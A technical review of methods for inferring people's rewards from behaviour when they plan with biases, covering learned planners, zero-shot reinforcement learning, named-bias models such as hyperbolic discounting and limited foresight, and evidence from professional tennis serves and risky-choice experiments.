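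$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial r} = \left( I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial v} \right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial r}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the final values, however many rounds it took to reach them. This suits exact planners and others whose calculation converges, but not the two-step walker, who stops after the third round, before the values have settled.

### Good predictions from a worthless reward

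Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, left the rewards in place, and checked how well each inferred planner and reward function predicted the demonstrator's actions. This is a harder test than fitting the original policies.

Joint training without the optimal start predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the optimal start and 62.0% for the planner learned from known rewards. It also had the highest accuracy for the eleven other demonstrators. Yet its inferred rewards were worth 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner's rewards were worth 98.1%, although it predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible moves. Accuracy is hard to interpret here because a square often has several optimal actions, and a planner is marked wrong if it picks a different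 one from the demonstrator.

Anyone choosing among these methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with nearly worthless rewards. The ambiguity between planner and reward appeared in a trained network, even with regularisation and one planner for all tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof left open whether practical training would avoid bad planner-reward pairs without help, and in this experiment it did not.

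All twelve demonstrators have exactly the same score in the table, 2.6% with a standard error of 3.7, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained little or no information about the behaviour. The failure doesn't look like a simple sign flip, because a machine that planned for the reversed reward function would head for the worst square and score well below zero, and these scores are close to zero.

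Rohin Shah had become less enthusiastic about the approach by the time the paper appeared, more than a year after he did the work. He still expected the impossibility result to matter more in theory than in practice. But he had lost confidence in methods that need a fixed structure, such as a world model fed into a differentiable planner, and in the broader goal of inferring a person's values completely so that a machine can optimise them. He preferred systems that start with an adequate idea of what people want and keep learning. He thought building in specific models of bias would probably be better in the near future, and expected that giving the algorithm more information would improve results.

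### Learning the reward without a planner

When the observer knows the rewards for some tasks, a network can learn to map behaviour directly to a reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network on the same pairs of rewards and behaviour that Shah and colleagues used to fit a planner. Learning the map directly removes the need to invert a planner.

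Schwarzer and colleagues reran the grid experiment with 30 random seeds. They used 5,000 tasks with known rewards for training, 2,000 for checking progress and 1,000 for the test. The direct network matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards for all twelve demonstrators and came close to the maximum score. They conjecture that the advantage comes from avoiding the planner, which has to approximate the demonstrator and then be inverted. This is consistent with the nine points that the network planner lost in the original experiment.

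They also prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the output approaches the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. The best policy for this average also has the highest expected value under the observer's uncertainty, because expected value is a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose 30% of the walkers in the training data look only two steps ahead and the rest plan exactly, with the café worth 4 and home worth 4 or 10 equally often. As before, there is a 23% chance that a walker who always goes to the café values home at 10, so the network learns to return about 5.4 for home. At the fork, that is worth 3.9, more than the café's 3.6, so a machine would take the walker home, although home is probably worth only 4.

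The network takes the 30% from the training data, and its answers are reliable only if the people it is later used on have the same mixture of habits. Schwarzer and colleagues state that the class of behaviour can be unknown but has to stay the same. The network also contains no model of how the person plans, so it can't predict what the walker will do when the shortcut opens.

Within those limits, the network can infer rewards from behaviour that no standard planner would explain. In a simulated task where a robot arm must pick up an object and carry it to a goal, the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the goal, without touching the object. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means being at the goal throughout, while one trained on the true rewards scored 0.90. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less.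 Consistent errors did little harm in these tests, because the network could learn where the right place was even when the arm reliably reached for the wrong one. Random errors permanently destroyed information.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. On a version of the same task with more misleading demonstrations, it scored 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 states per task. When the labelled states didn't cover all the states a policy might reach, the inferred reward function sometimes assigned high values to the wrong states, and the policies trained on it exploited these errors.

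### Networks that plan for any reward

Since Shah and colleagues' work, other researchers have built networks that accept almost any reward function and return action values without repeated updates. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) describes the aim of this field, zero-shot reinforcement learning, as learning optimal policies for all possible reward functions. These networks look like the accurate differentiable planner that the grid experiments lacked.

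The main idea is to separate where a policy leads from what the places are worth. For a given policy, the successor measure $M(s, a, s')$ is the discounted time that the agent will spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At the fork, turning towards home gives 1 for the fork itself, 0.9 and 0.81 for the two corners and 0.729 for home. Multiplying each entry by the state's reward and adding up gives the action value:

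$$Q_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

With home worth 10, this is 7.29. If home's worth changes to 20, the same measure gives 14.58 without any new planning.

But the measure is specific to one policy, and a different reward function may call for a different policy. An older approach, successor features, describes each state by a few chosen features, such as distance to the café, and learns the best policies for rewards that are weighted sums of those features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states that this approach guarantees an optimal policy for every reward function of this form. The guarantee does not cover other reward functions.

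Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features as well. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, explain how they work. One network, $B$, turns each state into a short list of numbers. Another, $F$, does the same for a state, an action and a code $z$ that stands for the task. Training makes the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$, multiplied by how common $s'$ is in the data, match the successor measure of the policy for that code. Putting this product into the formula for action values gives

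$$Q_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\, r(s)\, B(s) \,\big]$$

The code for a reward function is the average of the states' lists, each multiplied by that state's reward. The policy for a code takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If training succeeds exactly, this policy is optimal and $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ is the optimal action value. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in theory the method can handle any bounded reward function, whereas successor features can handle only those that the chosen features allow. In practice, the lists are short and the networks are approximate. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) reports that earlier versions worked only on toy problems and fairly simple movement tasks, and proposes improvements.

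These networks make the inverse problem much faster to solve. Pirotta and colleagues search for the code whose policy makes an expert's recorded actions most probable, so they adjust a short list of numbers instead of a reward for every state. This took about a minute for one demonstration, while the imitation methods they compared it with took three to thirteen hours. A faster version, which took under five seconds, puts a reward on every state the expert visited and computes the code from those rewards. This version resembles the greedy pair, which also rewards whatever the person did.

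These methods use an optimal planner. It is trained on records of an agent exploring the environment, never on the behaviour of the person whose wants are being inferred, and it always aims for the action with the highest value. Pirotta and colleagues count this as an advantage for imitation, since it limits the search to policies that are nearly optimal for some reward function. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) also describes the learned behaviours as near-optimal. The restriction may help when the person is an expert, but when the person has a systematic bias, these methods are faster yet still make the standard assumption that behaviour is near-optimal.

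The usual versions also fix the world model during training, whereas the planner that Shah and colleagues trained takes a new map as an input. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, address environments that later change, for example through friction or wear. They keep the trained network as it is but change the search for the code. The new search minimises the largest difference from the expert's policy that any change in the transition probabilities, within a set limit, could cause. This worked much better than the ordinary search when they changed the simulated environments. But the search still uses the expert's own policy as its target, so it doesn't protect against the expert's mistakes.

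Suppose the demonstrations were the two-step walker's evenings. An accurate forward-backward search would look for a code whose optimal policy goes to the café, so it would reach the same false limit on home's value as the observer who assumed exact planning.

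## Do planners built from named biases work better?

An observer who suspects that the walker is impatient can write down a planner with an unknown discount and infer the discount together with the reward. This approach falls between assuming a standard planner and training a neural network that could represent almost any planner. The observer chooses the bias and its form, and has to learn only the strength of the bias from the data, along with the reward.

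Let $b$ stand for the free numbers in such a planner and $r$ for the reward function. After seeing actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the observer's joint probability for the two is

$$P(r, b \mid a_{1:n}) \;\propto\; P(r)\,P(b)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{r,b}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The product is the probability that someone with this reward function and this bias would have taken all the recorded actions. Summing over every value of $b$ gives the probability of the reward function alone.

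Suppose a walker goes to the café on five evenings. Then the shortcut opens, putting home one step from the fork, and the walker goes home on the next five. The observer knows that the café is worth 4, the noise level is 1, the discount is either 0.9 or 0.5, and home is worth either 4 or 10. The observer starts by treating all four combinations of discount and home value as equally likely.

| Discount | Worth of home | Chance of café on the old map | Chance of home after the shortcut | Probability after ten evenings |
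|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 66% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.4% | over 99% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 68% | 95% | 88% |

After ten evenings, the best explanation by far is an impatient walker who values home at 10. An observer who fixed the discount at 0.9 would put the chance that home is worth 10 at about two in a million.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs. Its planner divides a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23 dollars today, and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44 dollars, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the 100 dollars is available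 immediately and worth 100, while the 110 dollars is a day away and worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the 100 dollars.

Evans and colleagues distinguish naive planners, which don't foresee such reversals, from sophisticated ones, which plan around them.

Naive and sophisticated planners can end up at different places for lunch in the same small town. One donut shop is five steps away, a second branch is six steps away, and a vegetarian café is eight steps away. The direct route to the café passes beside the second branch, at a point where the donuts are one step away and the café is three. Donuts have a reward of 10 and the café has a reward of 19, and a diner divides each reward by one plus the number of steps to it. At the start, the café is worth 19/9 = 2.11 and the nearer donut shop 10/6 = 1.67, so a naive diner sets off for the café. Beside the second branch, the donuts are worth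 10/2 = 5 and the café 19/4 = 4.75, so the diner goes in for donuts. A sophisticated diner foresees this and takes a ten-step route to the café that avoids the donuts, because 19/11 = 1.73 is still more than 1.67.

Someone who wanted donuts all along would have gone to the nearer shop, so the naive diner's walk is a mistake whether the diner prefers donuts or the café. With these numbers and no noise, the walk also implies that the café is worth between 15 and 20 to the diner. A diner who valued it less would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and one who valued it more would have walked past the donuts. The sophisticated diner's detour implies a narrower range, between 18.3 and 20.

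Evans and colleagues treat temptation as only one possible explanation for the diner's behavior. Their observer infers the rewards, the diner's beliefs about which places are open, the value of $k$, the noise level, and whether the diner is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Each gets an independent uniform prior, and a program computes the posterior exactly on a grid of values. If a noodle shop near the detour is closed, for example, the observer also considers that the diner may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

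In one example from Evans and colleagues, the diner chooses donuts in two out of three episodes and takes the detour to the café in the third. A model that assumes fixed preferences infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the third episode as noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows preferences to change, gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café.

### Human judges as the standard

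The diner is invented and has no true preferences to check, so Evans and colleagues asked people what explained the diner's walks. They told 120 judges that the diner knew the area and showed them earlier trips to the café. These judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. A second group was told nothing about the diner's knowledge or tastes and wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the naive walk and 40 for the detour. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the model and this group. In both rankings, false beliefs and plain preferences came above temptation, which ranks lower in the model because it works only for a narrow range of rewards.

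For the three episodes, 54% of 50 judges thought the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report this as a majority, but their margin of error is 7 points, so the true split could easily be even. The result is still some evidence that people don't judge by frequency alone, since a judge who only counted visits would have chosen donuts.

Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences about people are roughly those other people would make. But the judges may share the model's assumptions, including that the preference at the start of the walk is the real one and the preference at the shop door is a lapse. That assumption is normative, and someone enjoying a donut might reject it. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

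### Learning the map in someone's head

A person can also plan well but have wrong beliefs about what their actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) keeps the maximum causal entropy planner but gives it the transition probabilities that the person believes. The method first learns these beliefs from tasks whose rewards the researcher knows, then uses them to infer rewards in new tasks.

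Suppose that at the fork the café is worth 4, home is worth 10, and a walker with noise level 1 chooses each on half of the evenings. The two branches must look equally good to the walker, who therefore thinks there is only about a 49% chance that the road home is open (0.49 × 7.29 = 3.6). In the next town, the walker is equally pessimistic, the café is again worth 4, and the walker goes home on 90% of evenings. An observer who used the learned belief would infer that home is worth about 16 there, while one who assumed that the walker knew the road was open would infer 8.

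This depends on knowing the rewards in the first town. Otherwise, only the product of home's worth and the walker's confidence can be inferred, so a worth of 4.94 with complete confidence fits as well as 10 with 49%. Reddy and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. When their method learned beliefs from known tasks, it recovered accurate rewards from simulated users on a grid, while the standard method, which assumed the users' beliefs were true, failed. Learning beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

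Even with known rewards, one task isn't enough to infer a person's beliefs, because the belief that every key press leads to the best possible place would fit any behaviour in that task. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They can also restrict the beliefs to outcomes that some action could actually produce, which helps when the person's beliefs are close to the truth.

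Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites and seven adjustable physical settings. The learned beliefs described a slower game than the real one, which fits the players' tendency to crash as though they underestimated gravity. Reddy and colleagues used these beliefs to build an assistant that works out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then fires the thruster that comes closest to taking it there. Players with the assistant landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

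Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned beliefs are accurate. The support is indirect, because the craft also flew 30% slower on average with the assistant, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study with people didn't test reward inference. Reddy and colleagues also point out that players might make the same errors because they know the real physics but plan with a simpler version, since the full one is too much work.

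### What people leave out of the plan

Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) study planning with a simplified map in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Their observer computes a joint probability for the person's reward function and the simplified world model the person might be using. In their grid mazes, some of the large blocks in the way have light-blue notches that a person can walk through. Someone who hasn't noticed the notches treats each block as solid.

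In the hard case, a simulated person prefers a pink goal to a yellow one and doesn't notice notches. In one of three mazes, the person can walk around the blocks to the pink goal. In the other two, the only way to the pink goal is through a notch, so the person goes to the yellow goal. An observer that infers only rewards becomes confident that the person prefers yellow. The joint observer correctly infers that the person prefers pink, although it sees the person reach the pink goal only once.

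Rane and colleagues gave 100 people the same problem. In the hard case 70% named the right goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. The joint observer's answers correlated with the human ones at 0.970, and the reward-only observer's at 0.757. Each correlation is computed from only four scenarios, and most of the difference comes from the hard one. The joint observer's task was also easy, since it had only two options to choose between, noticing notches and not noticing them. Rane and colleagues say a hard-coded list like this would clearly be insufficient in real settings.

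*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* allows many more simplifications by modelling which objects a driver attends to. The driver picks a set of objects $C$ in situation $s$ and then plans as if nothing else existed:

$$P(C \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big( V(s, \pi_C) \;-\; |C| \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(s, C) \Big)$$

The first term is the real value of the resulting plan, and the second subtracts one point for each object in the set. In the third, $\phi_i$ might count the ice patches in the set, and the weight $\lambda_i$ is the driver's tendency to notice or overlook them. The observer knows the rewards and learns only the weights.

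With 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, the method recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well but did worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is 100 points, compared with 10 for a cone, so a driver inclined to overlook parked cars often notices them anyway, and the inclination has little effect on the driving. The method also recovered three weights for 215 simulated drivers, using about 12 minutes of driving from each, in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The other cars in these scenes followed recorded human driving.

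A comparison in the same work accounts for such a bias through the reward instead. A driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two ice patches about equally often. To fit this behavior, a standard method received the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, as well as adjust the noise and the discount. Its best fit was a more erratic driver who drove over one patch, largely avoided the other and sometimes never reached the goal.

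### How long people think

Some people stop planning early. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of computation as an unknown. Each person $i$ has their own distribution over budgets $\beta$, described by parameters $\eta_i$, and the policy averages over them:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} P(\beta \mid \eta_i)\; \pi_\beta(a \mid s;\, r)$$

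The method works with any algorithm that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time. At the fork, the third round of updates gives the choice of someone who stops planning after that round, and the fourth gives the choice of an exact planner. Computing the prediction for the largest budget therefore also gives the observer the predictions for every smaller one.

A planner can model effort separately from noise. A Boltzmann planner doesn't account for how hard the better option is to find. Jacob and colleagues describe someone who walks to the better of two exits in a maze where it is easy to find, but to the worse one in a maze where finding the better exit takes a longer search. If the best route has the same value in both mazes, no noise level in a Boltzmann planner explains the change.

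Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered each agent's search depth almost perfectly and predicted 44% of new actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. These were ideal conditions, because the agents used the search algorithm that the method assumed. The agents also chose partly at random, so even the true parameters wouldn't have predicted every action. Some of the remaining errors must therefore come from this randomness, although Jacob and colleagues suggest that they all come from the inferred rewards.

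The human data came from chess and from 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks ahead may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. In this game, the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. Across the maze and the two human tasks, the method matched or beat Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with skill and difficulty. These results are good evidence that budgets describe something real about people, but weaker evidence that inferring a budget leads to better rewards, especially in chess, where everyone wants to win.

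Kim and colleagues let the budget in their road and highway planner change with the situation, and they ran controls to separate the benefit of this from the benefit of a mixture's extra flexibility. The figures are the percentage of people's actions that each version predicted in new episodes.

| Version | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
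| Several depths, same mixture all episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, mixture depends on the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The third and fourth versions have the same number of parameters, so the last three or four points of the gain come from varying the depth with the state. A clone still predicts better than any of them, as expected, because it trains directly on people's actions.

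Modeling foresight better improved the predictions but hardly changed the inferred rewards. The rewards from the state-dependent planner correlated with those from the standard one at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Training the same method twice gave correlations that were not much higher, at 0.80 to 0.88. The true rewards were unknown, so there was no way to tell which planner's inferred rewards were closer to them.

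Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaires. People whose depth varied less tended to report more anxiety, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after controlling for the task score. Near other vehicles, more impulsive people shifted towards shallower planning on the road and deeper planning on the highway. Kim and colleagues interpret both shifts as exaggerations of what most participants did in each task. On the highway, the size of the shift was only weakly reproducible across training runs, so it is too early to use it to measure individuals.

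### An open-ended goal with a fixed planner

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a fixed planner and a flexible description of the goal. A person demonstrates a task one to three times by remote control, and a model trained on images and text proposes short programs that might describe the goal, such as "put the utensils in the pot, in order of size". A robot planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the goal. The planner has two noise levels, one for choosing a strategy and one for carrying it out, but the method doesn't learn any bias.

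The researchers knew the intended task, so they could check the result. On simple two-dimensional tasks with three demonstrations, the robot did the right thing in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% when the model proposed programs without the planner's scores. With a real robot arm and four longer tasks, the plans satisfied the goal in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. This is strong evidence for using a planner to infer goals from people's actions, but the comparison doesn't test whether allowing for biases helps, because neither version did so.

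The scoring itself would lead to wrong inferences about a biased person. Zandonati and colleagues explain that a detour suggests an extra goal only if a rational person would otherwise have gone directly. The sophisticated diner's detour would meet that condition, so the planner would infer that the diner wanted to go the long way round.

### What a short list of biases buys

| Work | Learned | Held fixed | Whose behaviour | What the test checked |
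|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Reward, beliefs, impatience, noise, naive or sophisticated | Form of the discounting and choice rule | Invented diners | Agreement with human judges |
| Reddy and colleagues | Beliefs about the world, then reward | Choice rule, discount | Simulated users and 12 people | Known reward in simulation; game success for people |
| Rane and colleagues | Reward, and which of two maps the person uses | Choice rule, discount | Simulated people | Known reward; agreement with human judges |
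| *Attention-aware inverse planning* | Attention weights | Reward, list of possible biases | Simulated drivers | Known weights |
| Jacob and colleagues | Reward and budget | Search algorithm | Simulated agents; human games | Known budgets in simulation; prediction for people |
| Kim and colleagues | Reward and depth in each state | Four possible depths, discount | 52 and 47 people | Prediction |
| Zandonati and colleagues | Goal | The whole planner | Human demonstrations | Known task |

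None of these tests involved learning a bias from people's behaviour and then checking the inferred reward function against a known one. The evidence for named biases therefore comes from simulations in which the true bias was one of the candidates, and from better predictions of real people's behaviour.

Planners built from named biases need much less data, at least in those simulations. Evans and colleagues draw conclusions from three walks, and the attention weights needed 12 minutes of driving, whereas Shah and colleagues gave their network 8,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator. A short list of biases also removes the degenerate pairs. A planner with one adjustable discount cannot encode a person's whole policy, and no discount between 0 and 1 makes it seek out what the person dislikes. Someone has to rule these planners out by assumption, and here the researcher does so by choosing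 the list.

### When the true bias is not on the list

The two-step walker, who goes to the café on the old map and home once the shortcut opens, could have made the same choices on the ten evenings at the fork. The observer considered only discounts but still gave 88% probability to the correct worth of home, because a steep discount can stand in for a short horizon. It often did so in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

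An observer who watched for more evenings would eventually see the difference. Suppose the observer also sees a map on which home is two steps from the fork. Measured in units of noise, the two-step walker's preference for home is 5.4 when home is one step away, 4.5 at two steps and −3.6 at three, so it drops by 0.9 and then by 8.1. Under constant or hyperbolic discounting, each further step lowers a reward's value by less than the step before. A planner that discounts in either way and fits the preferences at two and three steps must therefore have a preference of at least 12.6 at one step, which would mean going to the café on about three evenings in a million. The real walker goes there on four or five evenings in a thousand. The observer would have to watch the first map for about 220 evenings, on average, to see one such visit, so the few evenings that are enough to fit the discount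 are far too few to show that discounting is the wrong bias.

Leaving out an explanation can also distort the inferred reward. If Evans and colleagues had allowed only for temptation and noise, their observer would have interpreted the naive walk as a lapse by someone who preferred the café. When the judges had no background information, they more often thought the diner didn't know about the nearer shop or preferred the other branch.

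The remedy is a longer list of biases, but this loses some of the short list's advantage. Suppose the walker splits their evenings equally between the café, worth 4, and home, worth 10. The walker could be a pessimist who believes the road home is probably closed, could be impatient, with a discount of 0.63, or could stop planning one round short on half of the evenings. All three explanations fit equally well, even though the observer knows both rewards. Their predictions differ if home's worth doubles to 20. Visits to the café then fall to 3% of evenings for the pessimist and 7% for the impatient walker, but stay at 49% for the walker who sometimes stops planning too soon.

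## What other evidence can reveal a person's planner?

An experimenter can't double how much the walker enjoys being at home, but can pay them 10 for getting there. If the walker counts money in the same units, the payment distinguishes the three explanations just as doubling would. To learn how a planner responds to rewards, an observer has to see it act under several rewards and know how those rewards differ. Paid experiments and games can provide such observations.

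A payment can reveal the planner even if it isn't the walker's main reason for going. Suppose the observer knows that a walker is a Boltzmann planner with a constant discount, but doesn't know the discount, the noise level or how much the walker values either place. Paying the walker 1 at the café raises the log odds of going there by 0.9, and paying 1 at home lowers them by 0.729. Home is two steps further away, and a payment there has 0.81 times the effect, so the discount is $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 0.9. The noise level must then be 1. A walker who plans only two steps ahead would respond to a payment at the café but not to one at home.

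Payments let the observer reject planners that ignore rewards, as the known rewards do in Shah and colleagues' first algorithm. To also reject the mirror-image planner, which seeks low rewards instead of high ones, the observer must assume that people want to be paid, which few would dispute.

### Professional tennis players

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied professionals whose reward is easy to guess. In tennis, the same player serves throughout a game, which goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of two. The server has two tries at starting each point, and missing both loses it. Anderson and colleagues assume that the server wants only to win the game, so winning has a reward of 1 and losing a reward of 0. With the reward fixed, they could estimate what the servers believe. Rawat and Rust cite the study as an example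 of this, and add that it also needs reasonable restrictions on the form of the beliefs. (Rust is an author of both works.)

The data come from the Match Charting Project, an online database in which volunteers record professional matches. It shows whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body, but not its speed or spin, or where the receiver stood. The main analysis covers ten pairings of six former world number ones on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic.

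A server's beliefs consist of two probabilities for each direction: that the serve lands in, and that the server wins the point if it does. Both can vary with the side of the court, with whether it is a first or second serve, and with where the server aimed before. Anderson and colleagues compare three planners. One looks ahead through every possible score to the end of the game. Another plans only for the current point, and gives direction $d$ on a first serve the value

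$$Q(d) = p_{\text{in}}(d)\,p_{\text{win}}(d) + \big(1 - p_{\text{in}}(d)\big)\,V_2$$

where $V_2$ is the chance of winning the point with the second serve. The third planner leaves out the last term, as if there were no second serve. All three choose with Boltzmann noise.

A server who mixes directions as well as possible should win points equally often with each, since otherwise they could gain by using the better one more. One version of this test rejected equality for seven of the ten pairings, and another for six. Anderson and colleagues then computed the best strategy against the receiver's current play. It would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 92%, and Federer's from 82% to 88%. Under this strategy, Djokovic would generally aim first serves at Nadal's backhand, where he actually sent only 43% of them. Small advantages on each point grow over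 a game, so a server who wins 55% of points wins 62% of games. Anderson and colleagues don't advise copying the computed strategy, because the receiver would eventually adapt.

According to the paper's introduction, the planner for the current point fits best in most cases. By the paper's own criterion, which penalises extra parameters, it is the best model for only four of the ten pairings. The full-game planner is best for one. For the other five, the best model is either the planner that ignores the second serve or a statistical description with no planner. The evidence against full-game planning is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one alternative. To reproduce the observed serves, the full-game planner needed very pessimistic beliefs, which implied that Nadal would win 64% of his service games against Federer, when he actually won 79%.

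These players lose little by planning only for the current point. With accurate beliefs, Federer would win 87.0% of his service games against Djokovic this way, compared with 87.7% if he planned for the whole game. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers lose mainly because they misjudge their own and the receiver's strengths, and much less because they plan badly.

That conclusion depends on how much of the behaviour the model treats as noise. Nadal aimed 54% of his second serves to Djokovic at the body and 5% to the right. The estimated noise level for the current-point planner was about 0.0000065. At that level, if we treat all his second serves alike, he must believe that body serves win only 15 more points per million than serves to the right. At a noise level of 0.01, the same serves would imply that he believes the difference is 2.3 percentage points. The model also uses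 one set of probabilities to explain both where the players served and how the points turned out. The estimated beliefs are therefore a compromise between what a server seems to think and what really happened, and they may understate the server's errors.

Luck could explain some of the computed gains. Suppose all three directions really win 65% of points, and an observer estimates each from 200 serves. The direction that looks best will appear to win about 68%, and always choosing it will appear to raise the server's share of games from 83% to 87%. That is close to Federer's gain but far below Nadal's. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by trying the strategy on 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, and it still did better. But the variations are centred on the same estimates, so a direction that did well by luck still does well in most of them. Choosing the strategy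 from half the matches and trying it on the other half would be a harder test.

*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) found professionals closer to optimal. It used nearly half a million serves, and men's win rates matched the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to their own analysis, which includes body serves, allows for earlier serves and tests whole games. When they tested single points at the same scores, they rejected equality for only three of the ten pairings. So it is still unclear how much professionals lose by serving as they do.

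### Wrong beliefs, or a different reward?

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database but fixes the other half of the pair. He assumes that servers plan perfectly and estimates what they want. The decision he studies is how much risk to take. A riskier serve is more likely to win the point outright and also more likely to miss. In his model, a point won with the serve alone is worth 1 and a point won in a rally is worth $\beta$, so the server maximises

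$$P(\text{win the point}) + (\beta - 1)\,P(\text{win it in a rally})$$

The estimated $\beta$ was above 1 for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76 of them, and significantly below 1 for three. Dupuy estimates that without this taste for rallies, players would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points they serve. Over the 2025 US Open, that would raise each player's expected prize money by about $33,000, or 13.5%.

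Suppose a safe second serve lands in 95% of the time. Once in, it wins the point outright 10% of the time and through a rally 43% of the time. A riskier serve lands in 85% of the time, and the corresponding figures are 22% and 38%. The riskier serve wins 51.0% of points and the safe one 50.4%, so a server who cares only about winning should choose the riskier one. If the server values a rally win at 1.1 and an outright win at 1, the safe serve has the higher value, 0.544 to 0.542. But a server who cares only about winning, and believes they win rallies 10% more often than they do, makes the same calculation. In the formula, $\beta$ (here 1.1) multiplies the probability of winning a rally, and behaviour doesn't show whether it belongs to the reward or to the belief. Dupuy calls the weighted sum a "perceived" probability of winning.

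He gives other reasons to think that the taste for rallies is real. Players often talk about enjoyment, and top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. The practice figures are weak support, because rallies may take more practice. Showing servers their own statistics would be more informative, because a false belief should then fade but a taste for rallies shouldn't.

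Plenty of evidence from outside sport shows that money isn't the whole reward. Dupuy cites estimates that workers give up 8–20% of their pay for job qualities such as meaningful tasks, and that shoppers pay 5–30% more for fair-trade or ethically certified goods. The payments at the fork can still reveal the planner, as long as they leave the walker's other reasons unchanged. But someone who enjoyed the walk might stop enjoying it once it became a paid job.

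### Gambles with stated payoffs

In experiments on risky choice, the researcher tells participants the payoffs and probabilities, and so has less to guess about their beliefs. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between thousands of pairs of gambles and fitted neural networks to them. Some networks had to follow the form of an existing theory, such as multiplying a learned value for each payoff by a learned weight for each probability. Networks with more freedom predicted choices better, and the best ones let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. This is close to applying Shah and colleagues' method to real people, except that each choice is a single step, so the networks learn nothing about planning ahead.

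Even with stated payoffs, a single choice can have two explanations. Someone who takes £50 for certain over an even chance of £110 gives up £5 on average. They may value each further pound less, which is part of the reward, or they may treat an even chance as if it were below 45%, which is part of the planner. Dividing both chances by ten helps to separate these explanations. The choice is then between a 10% chance of £50 and a 5% chance of £110, and someone who weighs chances in proportion should still prefer the £50. If they switch to the £110, they aren't weighing chances in proportion.

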